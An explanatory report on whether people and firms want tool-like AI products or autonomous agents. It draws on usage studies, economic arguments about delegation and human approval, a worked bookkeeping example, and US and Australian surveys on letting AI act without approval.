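# Demand for AI tools and AI agents: what surveys and usage data show

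## Tool-like and agentic AI products, and how demand is measured

Companies sell broadly two kinds of AI products, tools and agents. A tool-like product responds to a request and leaves decisions and actions to the user. For example, if someone asks a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about flights to Lisbon, it lists some flights. An agentic product, or agent, pursues the user's goal by planning and taking several actions itself, using other software. It could search for flights, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay. The supply of agents has grown fast. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that 24 had launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. This growth in supply doesn't show whether people and firms want agents more than tools, which is harder to measure.

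Whether buyers want suggestions or want to hand over the whole job matters for forecasts, because a model's capabilities don't determine how people will use it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy (how much it decides and does without a person's approval or correction) separately from its capability. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent's model, tools and computer are fixed. The same agent could suggest search terms while the user does the research, draft a plan and split the work with the user, or do the research itself and occasionally check in about which areas to explore. Better models will mostly provide better suggestions if that is mostly what buyers want, but they will work unattended for long stretches if buyers want to hand over the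 job.

There is some evidence that people give AI models less autonomy than the models can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The evidence for it comes mainly from a single coding product, so the size of the gap elsewhere is uncertain.

### Competing definitions of an agent

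Researchers and companies disagree about where tools end and agents begin. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading developers define agents by different properties: OpenAI by whether they accomplish tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic by whether the model directs its own process and tool use.

These differences change the counts. Anthropic's usage study treats any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) uses a stricter rule. Yang, Yonack and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, studied the company's web browser, Comet, which has a built-in agent. They count a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email. They exclude searching the web and running code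 because, they argue, these exchange information with the outside world without changing it. So a chat in which the model runs a short program to add up a column of figures involves an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under Perplexity's.

Staufer and colleagues apply an even stricter test to whole products. To enter their index, a product had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), have permission to change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. Figures for "agent use" depend heavily on which of these definitions a study uses.

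### Four features of autonomy

Researchers usually describe autonomy as a single scale of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer.

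A single ladder of autonomy levels combines several features that often don't increase together. Engineers ran into this problem long before chatbots. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and colleagues extended the old scale across four types of function, so that a machine could, for example, be highly automated at gathering information but barely automated at acting on it. For questions of demand, it helps to separate who starts the activity, whether the system acts or only advises, how often a person approves, and how long the system runs alone, because a buyer can easily want more of one and less of another.

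A chatbot starts working when a user prompts it, while an agent that a firm has deployed may start when an email arrives or a database record changes, as Staufer and colleagues found for several business platforms. VentureBeat covered Pulse, a ChatGPT feature for daily personalised research that also starts by itself but only informs and suggests. For example, it might draft a sample meeting agenda or remind someone to buy a birthday present. This section counts drafting an email as advice and sending it as action.

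How often a person approves an agent's actions depends partly on settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch on auto-approve to let it act without asking. Browser agents differ considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent that operates websites for the user. The agent asked permission before purchases, required the user to watch while it sent emails, and refused bank transfers. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet had no comparable safeguards at the end of 2025, and once the user had sent a request, it ran to completion with little chance for anyone to intervene.

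Running time is the easiest of the four to measure. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. Running time is only a rough guide to autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model does the same job in less time, so it looks less autonomous.

The table places six common products on the four features. The entries describe typical behaviour, and individual products stray from them.

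| Product | Who starts | Acts or advises | How often a person approves | How long it runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, with each message | Advises | The user decides what to do with every answer | One reply |
| Code autocomplete | The software, as the user types | Advises, by proposing code | Every suggestion | A moment |
| Coding agent | The user, with a task | Acts: edits files, runs commands | From every action to none, depending on settings | Seconds to hours |
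| Browser agent | The user, with a task | Acts: clicks, fills in forms, buys | Before risky steps, or not at all | Until the task ends |
| Personal agent | The user or the agent | Both | Before sensitive actions, under rules the user can set | Continuously, in the background |
| Companion app | Usually the user; some apps send the first message | Converses | Little to approve | One reply |

Code autocomplete belongs firmly at the tool-like end because the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, even though it starts repeatedly without being asked. Feng and colleagues put it at their lowest level.

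A personal agent is an always-on consumer agent linked to the user's accounts, which can act or make contact without a new prompt. OpenAI's version, called dots, launched in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and that users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. A dot is about as autonomous as consumer products get in who starts a task and how long it runs, but its freedom to act without approval is more limited. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot may do on its own and that a separate check takes place before it acts. In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and begins the refund request only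 after the user agrees. A single autonomy score would hide a user's preference for an agent that takes the initiative but still asks for approval.

Companion apps fit the scheme least well because people use them mainly for the conversation itself, with an AI character or partner. Someone can use such an app for hours without showing any interest in delegation, which means handing a whole task to an AI system instead of working through it together.

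### The boundary inside a single product

Usage data usually come sorted by product, with ChatGPT under "chat" and a coding agent under "agents". That sorting is cruder than it looks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic co-authors, compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, and so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. (A turn is one request together with the work the system does in response.)

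About two in five Codex turns involved no outside tool, while more than one in five ChatGPT turns involved at least one. ChatGPT also has far more users than Codex, so its smaller share could easily mean more turns. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is an imperfect proxy, because a plain question can trigger a web search and some agentic work needs few tools. The ChatGPT figure would presumably fall under Perplexity's stricter rule, since web searches would not count.

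The overlap between tools and agents is partly deliberate. When OpenAI launched its browser-using agent in 2025, it advertised that people could move from a simple conversation to requesting actions in the same chat. Staufer and colleagues therefore give such products a range of levels. They put regular chat at the lowest of the five levels and deep research, a mode in which the system gathers sources and writes a long report, at three to five. Counts of weekly ChatGPT users alone do not separate people who asked for a recipe from people who had the system spend half an hour on a market survey.

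### What people say and what they choose

Evidence about demand covers stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they want or would do, typically in a survey. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want, given the options, prices and defaults they faced.

Surveys can reach people who have never used an agent and cover products that nobody sells yet. But people often answer differently when no money or effort is at stake, a pattern economists call hypothetical bias. Actual choices do involve money or effort, but a choice is evidence only about the options on offer and the person who made it. If a company buys a chatbot licence and an employee uses the chatbot every day, we learn little about whether the employee would prefer an agent, and the purchase tells us more about the employer.

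Three quantities describe use, and headlines often mix them up. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a product at least once in a given period. Intensity is how much those users use it. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product after a given time. For a fixed population, total use is population times adoption times average intensity.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff. In January, 400 of them use an AI product for an average of 10 tasks a week each, or 4,000 tasks in total. By June, only 300 use it, but they average 20 tasks a week, or 6,000 in total. Adoption has fallen from 40% to 30%, while total use has risen by half. A newspaper could cite the first change as evidence that workers are abandoning AI, or the second as evidence of an AI boom. If 240 of the June users were also using the product in January, retention is 60%, because 240 of the original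 400 users remain.

Average intensity can also rise when light users leave, even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose instead that the only change had been that 100 of the 400 users, who each did two tasks a week, left. The average would have risen from 10 tasks a week to about 12.7, while total use fell from 4,000 to 3,800.

Real data show similar gaps between the measures. Yang and colleagues compared people who got Comet at its launch with those who got it when it opened to everyone. The early group were about twice as likely to try the agent but made nine times as many agentic requests per person. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reported in a study of the product that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That figure measures intensity of use and leaves out people who tried the product and stopped, or never tried it.

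Demand for agents is also harder to measure with the usual units. A chatbot conversation is roughly one exchange of questions and answers, but one request to an agent can start hours of work. Johnston and colleagues therefore think that counts of active users, chats and messages will become less informative, and suggest tracking the difficulty of delegated tasks, running time and the number of agents a person runs at once. They rely heavily on output tokens, the units of text a model generates. Token counts measure volume better than user counts do, but a system that generates a lot of text to accomplish little will also have a high count.

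### Usage depends on the offer

A usage figure measures demand for one version of a product, at one price, among people who knew about it. If any of these changes, the figure can change even when people still want the same things.

Usage differs from demand most clearly when price or access keeps people from using a product. When OpenAI launched dots, it offered them only on its more expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI added dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. Plus subscribers' use of dots in October was zero because they did not yet have access, so it doesn't measure how much they wanted them.

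Perplexity also released Comet in stages. Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list got it in July 2025, those paying $20 a month got it in August, and everyone else got it in October. The heavy early users in Yang and colleagues' data were therefore largely people who already paid a great deal for AI, and their behaviour is a poor guide to the general public's. OpenAI limited most paying subscribers to 40 messages a month with its 2025 agent unless they bought credits, so we can't tell from their logs how they would have used it with a higher limit.

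Agents are also improving quickly. Yang and colleagues ended their sample on October 22, 2025 because Perplexity began releasing a new version of the agent the next day. It performed 23% better than the old one, and they expected this to affect how people used it. A low adoption figure from 2025 may reflect a sensible judgement that the product was mediocre, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of a lasting dislike of agents.

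The effect of defaults is harder to see in the data. Claude Code asks before each action by default, so a session with manual approvals may come from a cautious user or from one who never opened the settings. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. Many employees there will have access to an agent they did not ask for, so a count of accounts with access would overstate how many people chose one.

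How well people understand agents also affects how much they use them. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. Such people might use agents more with experience or a clearer product, even if their wish for help stayed the same. Misunderstanding can also inflate agent use. Before its 2025 agent, OpenAI offered Operator, which could click and type on websites, and deep research, which could only read and summarise. The company found that many requests people gave Operator suited deep research better. A tally of Operator requests would therefore have overstated demand for a system that acts, because it would have included people better served by a good report.

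## Economic arguments about whether buyers will prefer agents

The debate over tools and agents began well before capable versions of either were on sale. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between them. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve a measurable aim. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action.

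Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver choose another. He pointed out that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he expected the same of an AI with general, human-level abilities. He thought such a tool could be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent, and that people should picture advanced AI this way by default.

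This was mainly an argument about safety. As a prediction about what people will buy, it also depends on most of the value being in the calculation. That's plausible for someone who is driving anyway and only needs a route, but much less so for someone with 80 invoices to pay, who already knows what to do and wants it done.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later updates, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be both more useful to buyers and more intelligent than tool AIs.

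The economic case for agents starts from the claim that buyers want outcomes and that advice is a poor substitute. In Branwen's version of the Google Maps example, people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same claim about current products, saying that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and their users want it.

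Branwen's claim is strongest for chores with a clear end point. In other cases, people can want an outcome but still want to decide for themselves what it should be. Someone choosing a flat may not know what they want until they have compared several, so an agent that skipped the comparison would remove part of what they were after.

Branwen also argues that people slow the system down. Suppose the software takes five minutes to do a job and a person takes five more to approve the result. Even infinitely fast software would only halve the total time, and the person would then account for all of it. So the better the AI gets, the more a business gains by removing the approver, perhaps even if the AI is worse in some other respects. Branwen's clearest case is high-frequency trading, where firms can't put many people in the loop. Human checkers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess",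 where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Chess and trading are unusually favourable cases for agents. Both produce a clear score, so it's easy to tell whether the human is helping, and traders also compete on speed. Delay matters less in most office work. For example, a firm that pays its suppliers on Friday instead of Tuesday usually loses little. The main drawback of keeping a person involved in such work is the time they spend on it, which may be short.

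The technical argument for agents is that a system that can choose what data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more efficiently than one that can't. Branwen adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by choosing not to act, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

However, most of these choices don't require control over the user's money or accounts. ChatGPT's deep research mode, for example, chooses what to read but leaves any action to the user. The technical case is therefore a good reason to expect products that run for longer and pick their own sources, but a weak reason to expect buyers to let them spend money. Buyers also have to trust an agent to decline to act at the right moments, which isn't necessary with a product that can't make payments.

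Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain. Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

### Bounded services and the decisions people keep

People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that a collection of specialised services could do all of it, including developing new services. There would then be little practical reason to build a single agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

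Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks, such as software that books a flight and then stops, so this isn't a prediction that buyers will prefer tools. His account of which decisions people will keep is what matters for demand. Where speed is critical, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, he expects competition to push people into handing control to AI, much as Branwen does. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and vaguer criteria. For these, Drexler argues that a system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so a person can keep the choice and lose little by it. He also considers human oversight a source of value in design work, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

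Choosing from the menu could become a formality. Branwen expects people to check less as they come to trust a system, and cites signs that military drone operators were starting to rubber-stamp decisions. Drexler himself suggests that a decision-maker in a hurry could scan the options and make a gut choice, which preserves the person's authority but not much of their judgement. Even so, a person who insists on making that choice will buy a product that offers it, which is enough to affect a forecast of demand.

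### Control, slow adoption and non-agentic systems

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption move at different speeds. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes fields to lag decades behind technical capability, because institutions, organisations and regulation change slowly, as they did with electricity.

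Narayanan and Kapoor also think that business incentives often favour control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be worth deploying. They count auditing a sample of the work, monitoring for anomalies and limiting what the system can access as forms of control, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

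Slow adoption doesn't rule out an eventual preference for agents, since a hospital that takes fifteen years to adopt one may still prefer it in the end. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Organisational delay also matters less for individuals, who can give an agent their own errands without waiting for anyone to rewrite a procedure.

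Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a safety case for non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain data and answers questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world. The proposal concerns what developers should build, and it could be right even if every buyer wanted an agent. But they also suggest using the system to estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and to block the action if the chance is too high. A reliable check would make agents safer to use, so a successful non-agentic system might well increase demand for agents.

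### Supervision and checking

The value of delegating work to an agent depends heavily on the human work that remains. Johnston and colleagues credit Zoe Hitzig and colleagues with the argument that supervision, checking and coordination become central to the value of AI as people move from assistance to delegation. Their evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and attributed its decisions to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

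The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

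People who understood the task delegated more per instruction and also got better results, as we'd expect if directing and checking the work matter a lot. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, month and estimated value, which rules out some other explanations. But the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so the model may have rated some users as more expert simply because their sessions went smoothly.

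Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the point to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so checking becomes the main limit on growth. People may still delegate work before they can check it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to delegate and how carefully to check. The worker has to put in the effort of checking, while the employer judges the outcome, so a worker could reasonably delegate a task that the employer would rather the worker had done. Huang and colleagues also cite research in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where it was less accurate. Workers can therefore use agents heavily even when the firms paying for them get poor returns.

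### When delegation pays: a worked example

Setting aside the price of the product, a user gains by delegating a task when

**time saved > time to specify the task + time to check the result + (probability of an error × cost of the error)**

Here, the time saved is the time the user would have spent doing the task, and the probability is the chance that an error gets past the check.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 60 minutes a month paying 80 invoices by hand. With an agent, she would need 5 minutes to give instructions and 10 to check the result. There is a 5% chance that she misses a mistake, which would take two hours to fix, so errors add an expected 6 minutes (5% of 120). Delegating would therefore take 21 minutes in total, saving her 39 minutes a month.

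Now suppose that a mistake takes 25 hours to fix, perhaps because a large payment goes to the wrong company. The expected time lost to errors rises to 75 minutes and the total to 90, so she should do the job by hand. If the agent improves until only 1% of months contain a mistake, the total drops to 30 minutes and delegating saves time again. When mistakes are this serious, the break-even error rate is 3%.

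The bookkeeper could also use a tool that fills in each payment for her to confirm. Suppose this takes 25 minutes, and she makes no mistakes of her own with either method. The table shows the expected time for each option, in minutes.

| Method | A mistake costs 2 hours | A mistake costs 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 |
| With a tool | 25 | 25 |
| Agent, 5% error rate | 21 | 90 |
| Agent, 1% error rate | 16 | 30 |

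At high stakes, the agent with a 1% error rate is better than working by hand but worse than using the tool. To beat the tool, it would need an error rate below about 0.7%. Because good tools lower the error rate an agent must achieve to be preferred, forecasts that compare agents only with unaided people will overestimate demand for agents.

Human error strengthens the case for the agent, a point Branwen makes about chess. If the bookkeeper also makes a serious mistake in 1% of the months when she uses the tool, the expected time with the tool at high stakes rises from 25 minutes to 40, compared with 30 for the agent.

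Even when mistakes are quick to fix, slow checking can make the agent take more time than the tool. If checking took 20 minutes instead of 10, the agent with a 5% error rate would take 31 minutes of the bookkeeper's time, more than the tool would. Constant approvals would take even longer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that requiring confirmation of every action can eliminate the value of delegation. If the bookkeeper spent 30 seconds approving each of the 80 payments, that would add 40 minutes. Even if the approvals caught every mistake, she would spend 55 minutes on a job she could do herself in an hour.

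An agent can save a person more work on a longer task, but it is also more likely to make an error. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, who find that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out a chain of adjacent steps. One reason is that a person who hands over the whole chain gives instructions and checks the result once, instead of at every step. But if each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about 90% of the time.

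### Predictions that separate the arguments

Fast growth in coding agents is weak evidence for any one of these positions, because most of them predict it. Automated tests make code fairly easy to check, programmers can undo many mistakes before they cause harm, and an individual can start using an agent without reorganising a company.

If Branwen is right, people will require approval for fewer actions as agents improve, even where mistakes are expensive, and firms that keep people in the loop will lose business to those that don't. When advice and action are available at the same price and quality, a growing share of people should choose action. If Drexler is right, delegated execution could still rise steeply, but people would keep deciding what to do. It would be evidence against his argument if users' share of planning decisions on consequential work fell from 70% to 20% and they were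 happy with the results.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations with access to the same model will adopt agents at very different rates, and adoption will follow changes in procedures and liability more closely than it follows model releases. They would struggle to explain a jump in autonomous use across banks and hospitals within months of a better model. If the argument about supervision is right, agents will spread first where checking their work takes little effort, and people who know the subject will keep getting more out of them than people who don't. Anthropic's researchers note that if experts' advantage shrank, it would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgement users now bring.

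The most informative cases will be high-stakes tasks at which agents have become more reliable than people. Suppose an agent makes fewer payment errors than a firm's bookkeeper. Branwen's argument implies that competition will push the firm to let the agent run without her. On Drexler's account, she may stop approving payments but will still decide which suppliers to use. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect her to keep approving payments until the firm, its auditors and its bank have changed their rules.

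## What the public and workers say in surveys

Most opinion polls about AI ask about chatbots or AI in general, so good evidence on agents is limited. The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, often by home address. Others use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take surveys online and may be unusually comfortable with technology.

When Pew Research Center (2026) asked a probability sample of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named agents. About half (49%) said they ever use a chatbot. Some already owned a device that uses AI to act on its own, such as a vacuum cleaner (13%) or a thermostat (11%). Presumably few of them think of a robot vacuum as an agent, so people can accept AI doing a narrow chore on its own without having any opinion about agents.

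### How many people say they use agents

In March 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 2,021 US adults, about half of whom had used an AI service in the past week (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026). Ipsos showed these users a list of ways to interact with AI and asked them to select all they had ever tried. Of these users, 75% selected typing a question or prompt, while 9% selected "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks (e.g., autonomous AI agent)" (Ipsos, 2026). That 9% is equivalent to between 4% and 5% of all adults. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Ipsos didn't ask people who had used an agent before but no AI that week. Some people may also have used an agentic feature of a chatbot without recognising the description.

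Eight months later, SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, published a very different figure. In its online survey of 2,026 US adults, 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

The two figures can't both be right if "agent" means the same thing in each. Growth could explain some of the gap, since consumer agents such as OpenAI's dots launched between the two surveys. But other polls from 2026 make it hard to believe that 68% of adults were using agents every week. In April, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how often they used any form of AI, giving chatbots, recommendation systems, voice assistants and agents as examples, and only 48% said they used it weekly. In October, the market-research firm Conjointly found that just 32% of 1,385 US adults would consider using a personal AI agent.

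Many of SEON's respondents probably counted ChatGPT, a voice assistant or a shop's support chatbot as an agent, and even researchers disagree about the term. If so, the 68% is an estimate of how many people use any AI weekly. Even then it looks high, because Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults from July 2026, found that 72% had ever used a major AI tool.

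SEON also has an interest in showing that agents are common and risky, since firms that believe this are more likely to buy fraud prevention. The survey's more specific questions are still useful because the answers depend less on what people think an agent is. Half of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even to complete a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, compared with 38% who would share their location.

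### Letting an agent act without approval

Conjointly put the same questions to 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026. It sells market research, so it has less obvious reason than SEON to want a particular answer. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% would consider using a personal agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Conjointly also asked which of ten common tasks people would let an agent do without checking first. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, and 17% would let it manage their calendar or reserve a restaurant table. Only 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase. Half would allow none of the ten, compared with 40% in the US.

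In both countries, more people seem willing to let an agent do some task unchecked than would consider using one. If half of Australians would allow at least one task but only 26% would consider using an agent, at least 24% would allow a task but were unwilling or unsure about using an agent. Loss of control can't be this group's only objection. They may not see enough benefit in having an agent manage their shopping list.

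Purchases show how much the wording of a question matters. Several companies with an interest in AI shopping have asked about them:

- Accenture, a consultancy that helps firms adopt AI, found that about one in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without approval, according to Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*.
- Croud, a marketing agency, found in August 2026 that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without approving the individual transaction, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports.
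- Horizon Media, an advertising agency, found that 33% of consumers are comfortable letting AI complete a purchase, according to Chain Store Age.
- Quad, a marketing company, found that 39% of Americans trust agents with everyday purchases and 34% are comfortable with AI buying larger items, according to Russell, in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*.

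In its April survey, YouGov told people to imagine an agent shopping for them and asked "how much would you be comfortable with it spending without your final approval?" Most (56%) would not let AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would approve every transaction. The remaining 20% or so would allow some unapproved spending, including 10% who would allow more than $25. In another YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases on their behalf.

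| Survey | What people would let AI do | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Conjointly (Australia) | Make a purchase without approval | 7% |
| Accenture | Complete transactions without approval | About 10% |
| YouGov (US, April 2026) | Spend more than $25 without approval | 10% |
| YouGov (US, April 2026) | Spend any amount without approval | About 20% |
| Horizon Media | Complete a purchase | 33% |
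| Quad (US) | Make everyday purchases | 39% |
| YouGov (US) | Make purchases on their behalf | 42% |
| Croud (US) | Buy something without approval of the individual transaction | 69% |

Much of this spread probably comes from whether the question mentions approval. Someone can agree to let AI "make purchases" while assuming they will see the basket first. Croud's result doesn't fit this pattern, since its question ruled out approval of each transaction. But the survey counted anyone who would hand over at least some buying, and respondents trusted AI most with routine purchases, so the 69% could include people who would only let AI reorder toothpaste. Croud also advises brands on marketing, and those brands have more reason to seek advice if the public is ready for AI shopping. I expect YouGov's April question is the best guide to the US public, because it separates refusing, approving and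 setting a limit.

General questions about trust are even less informative. Accenture also reported that 74% of people in its survey trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, although only about one in ten would let an agent complete a transaction without approval. The consultancy EY (2026) found that 74% of UK respondents had used AI in the past six months, but only 14% would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. The 14% probably understates how many people would accept an agent with limits, because "fully autonomous" is an especially off-putting description.

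### Tasks, stakes and reversibility

It's hard to learn which tasks people want to delegate by comparing surveys, because the surveys also differ in their samples and questions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, avoided this by asking the same people the same questions about different tasks. They described 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each rated one randomly chosen task from each area. Respondents assumed AI could do the whole task, then chose how much of it they would want AI to do.

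People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases, a lot of it in 26%, a moderate amount in 26%, a little in 18% and none in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but people were divided on it. It had the third-highest share of people who wanted AI to do everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (19%).

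Travel ranked first in this study, yet only 8% of Australians surveyed by Conjointly would let an agent book a trip without their checking it first. Some of the difference comes from the samples. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI, and 62% of them felt positive about it, whereas Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The two questions also measure different things, because someone can want an agent to do all the work of arranging a trip and still want to approve the booking.

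Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and find support for it in people's written answers about how AI should do each task. In about 48% of these answers, people asked for AI to carry out the task itself, in 66% they asked for it to help or work alongside them, and in 26% they asked for both. One participant wanted AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People explicitly asked to approve or review AI's work, or to have the final say, in only 9% of answers. The researchers hadn't asked about approval in that question, so we can't tell whether people who didn't mention it were willing to go without it or assumed they would have it.

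They also asked what people would pay to automate each task. The median was $5 a month, and 31% of answers were zero. Workplace tasks had the highest median, at $8.99. People who wanted more automation were more likely to say they would pay something, but among people willing to pay, those who wanted more automation didn't offer significantly more. A company could charge more than $5 for an agent that handles many tasks, though people may overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical.

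People are more reluctant to let AI act alone when the stakes are higher. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without human oversight. It found that 65% definitely would not let AI fly their plane, and 57% definitely would not let it drive their family on the highway. The most acceptable tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling calls and messages, which 28% would definitely or probably allow. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist with these decisions, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

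These last questions mostly concern decisions that institutions make about people. Someone who objects to an AI rejecting their loan application might still want an agent to fill it in, so the Rutgers results are weak evidence about demand for personal agents. They do suggest that people distinguish between an AI that advises and one that decides, even when the decision is about them.

Reversibility also seems to matter, though there is less evidence for it. When SEON asked what would increase trust in agents, 50% chose human support if something went wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% chose strong identity verification, while 23% said nothing would. Conjointly's ranking fits this too, since it's easier to delete an item from a shopping list than to get a refund for a flight, but flights also cost more. To separate the effects of reversibility and price, a survey would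 have to offer the same purchase with and without free cancellation.

### Age and experience

Older people are much less interested in agents. In Conjointly's Australian survey, 38% of people under 30 would consider a personal agent, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55. But the youngest adults are not always the most willing. In SEON's survey, 34% of Millennials were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 47% of Gen Z, 52% of Gen X and 65% of Boomers. Young Americans are also becoming more negative about AI in general. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Demand for agents won't necessarily rise as younger generations replace older ones.

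Experience with AI makes a larger difference than age in most of these surveys. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. Willingness is also higher among people who have used AI for everyday tasks. In the April survey, 34% of people who had used AI to find recipes would refuse to let an agent shop for them, compared with 56% of everyone. In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, from the payments research and news company PYMNTS, Webster (2026) similarly writes that experience with AI and pressure predict who will hand over control first.

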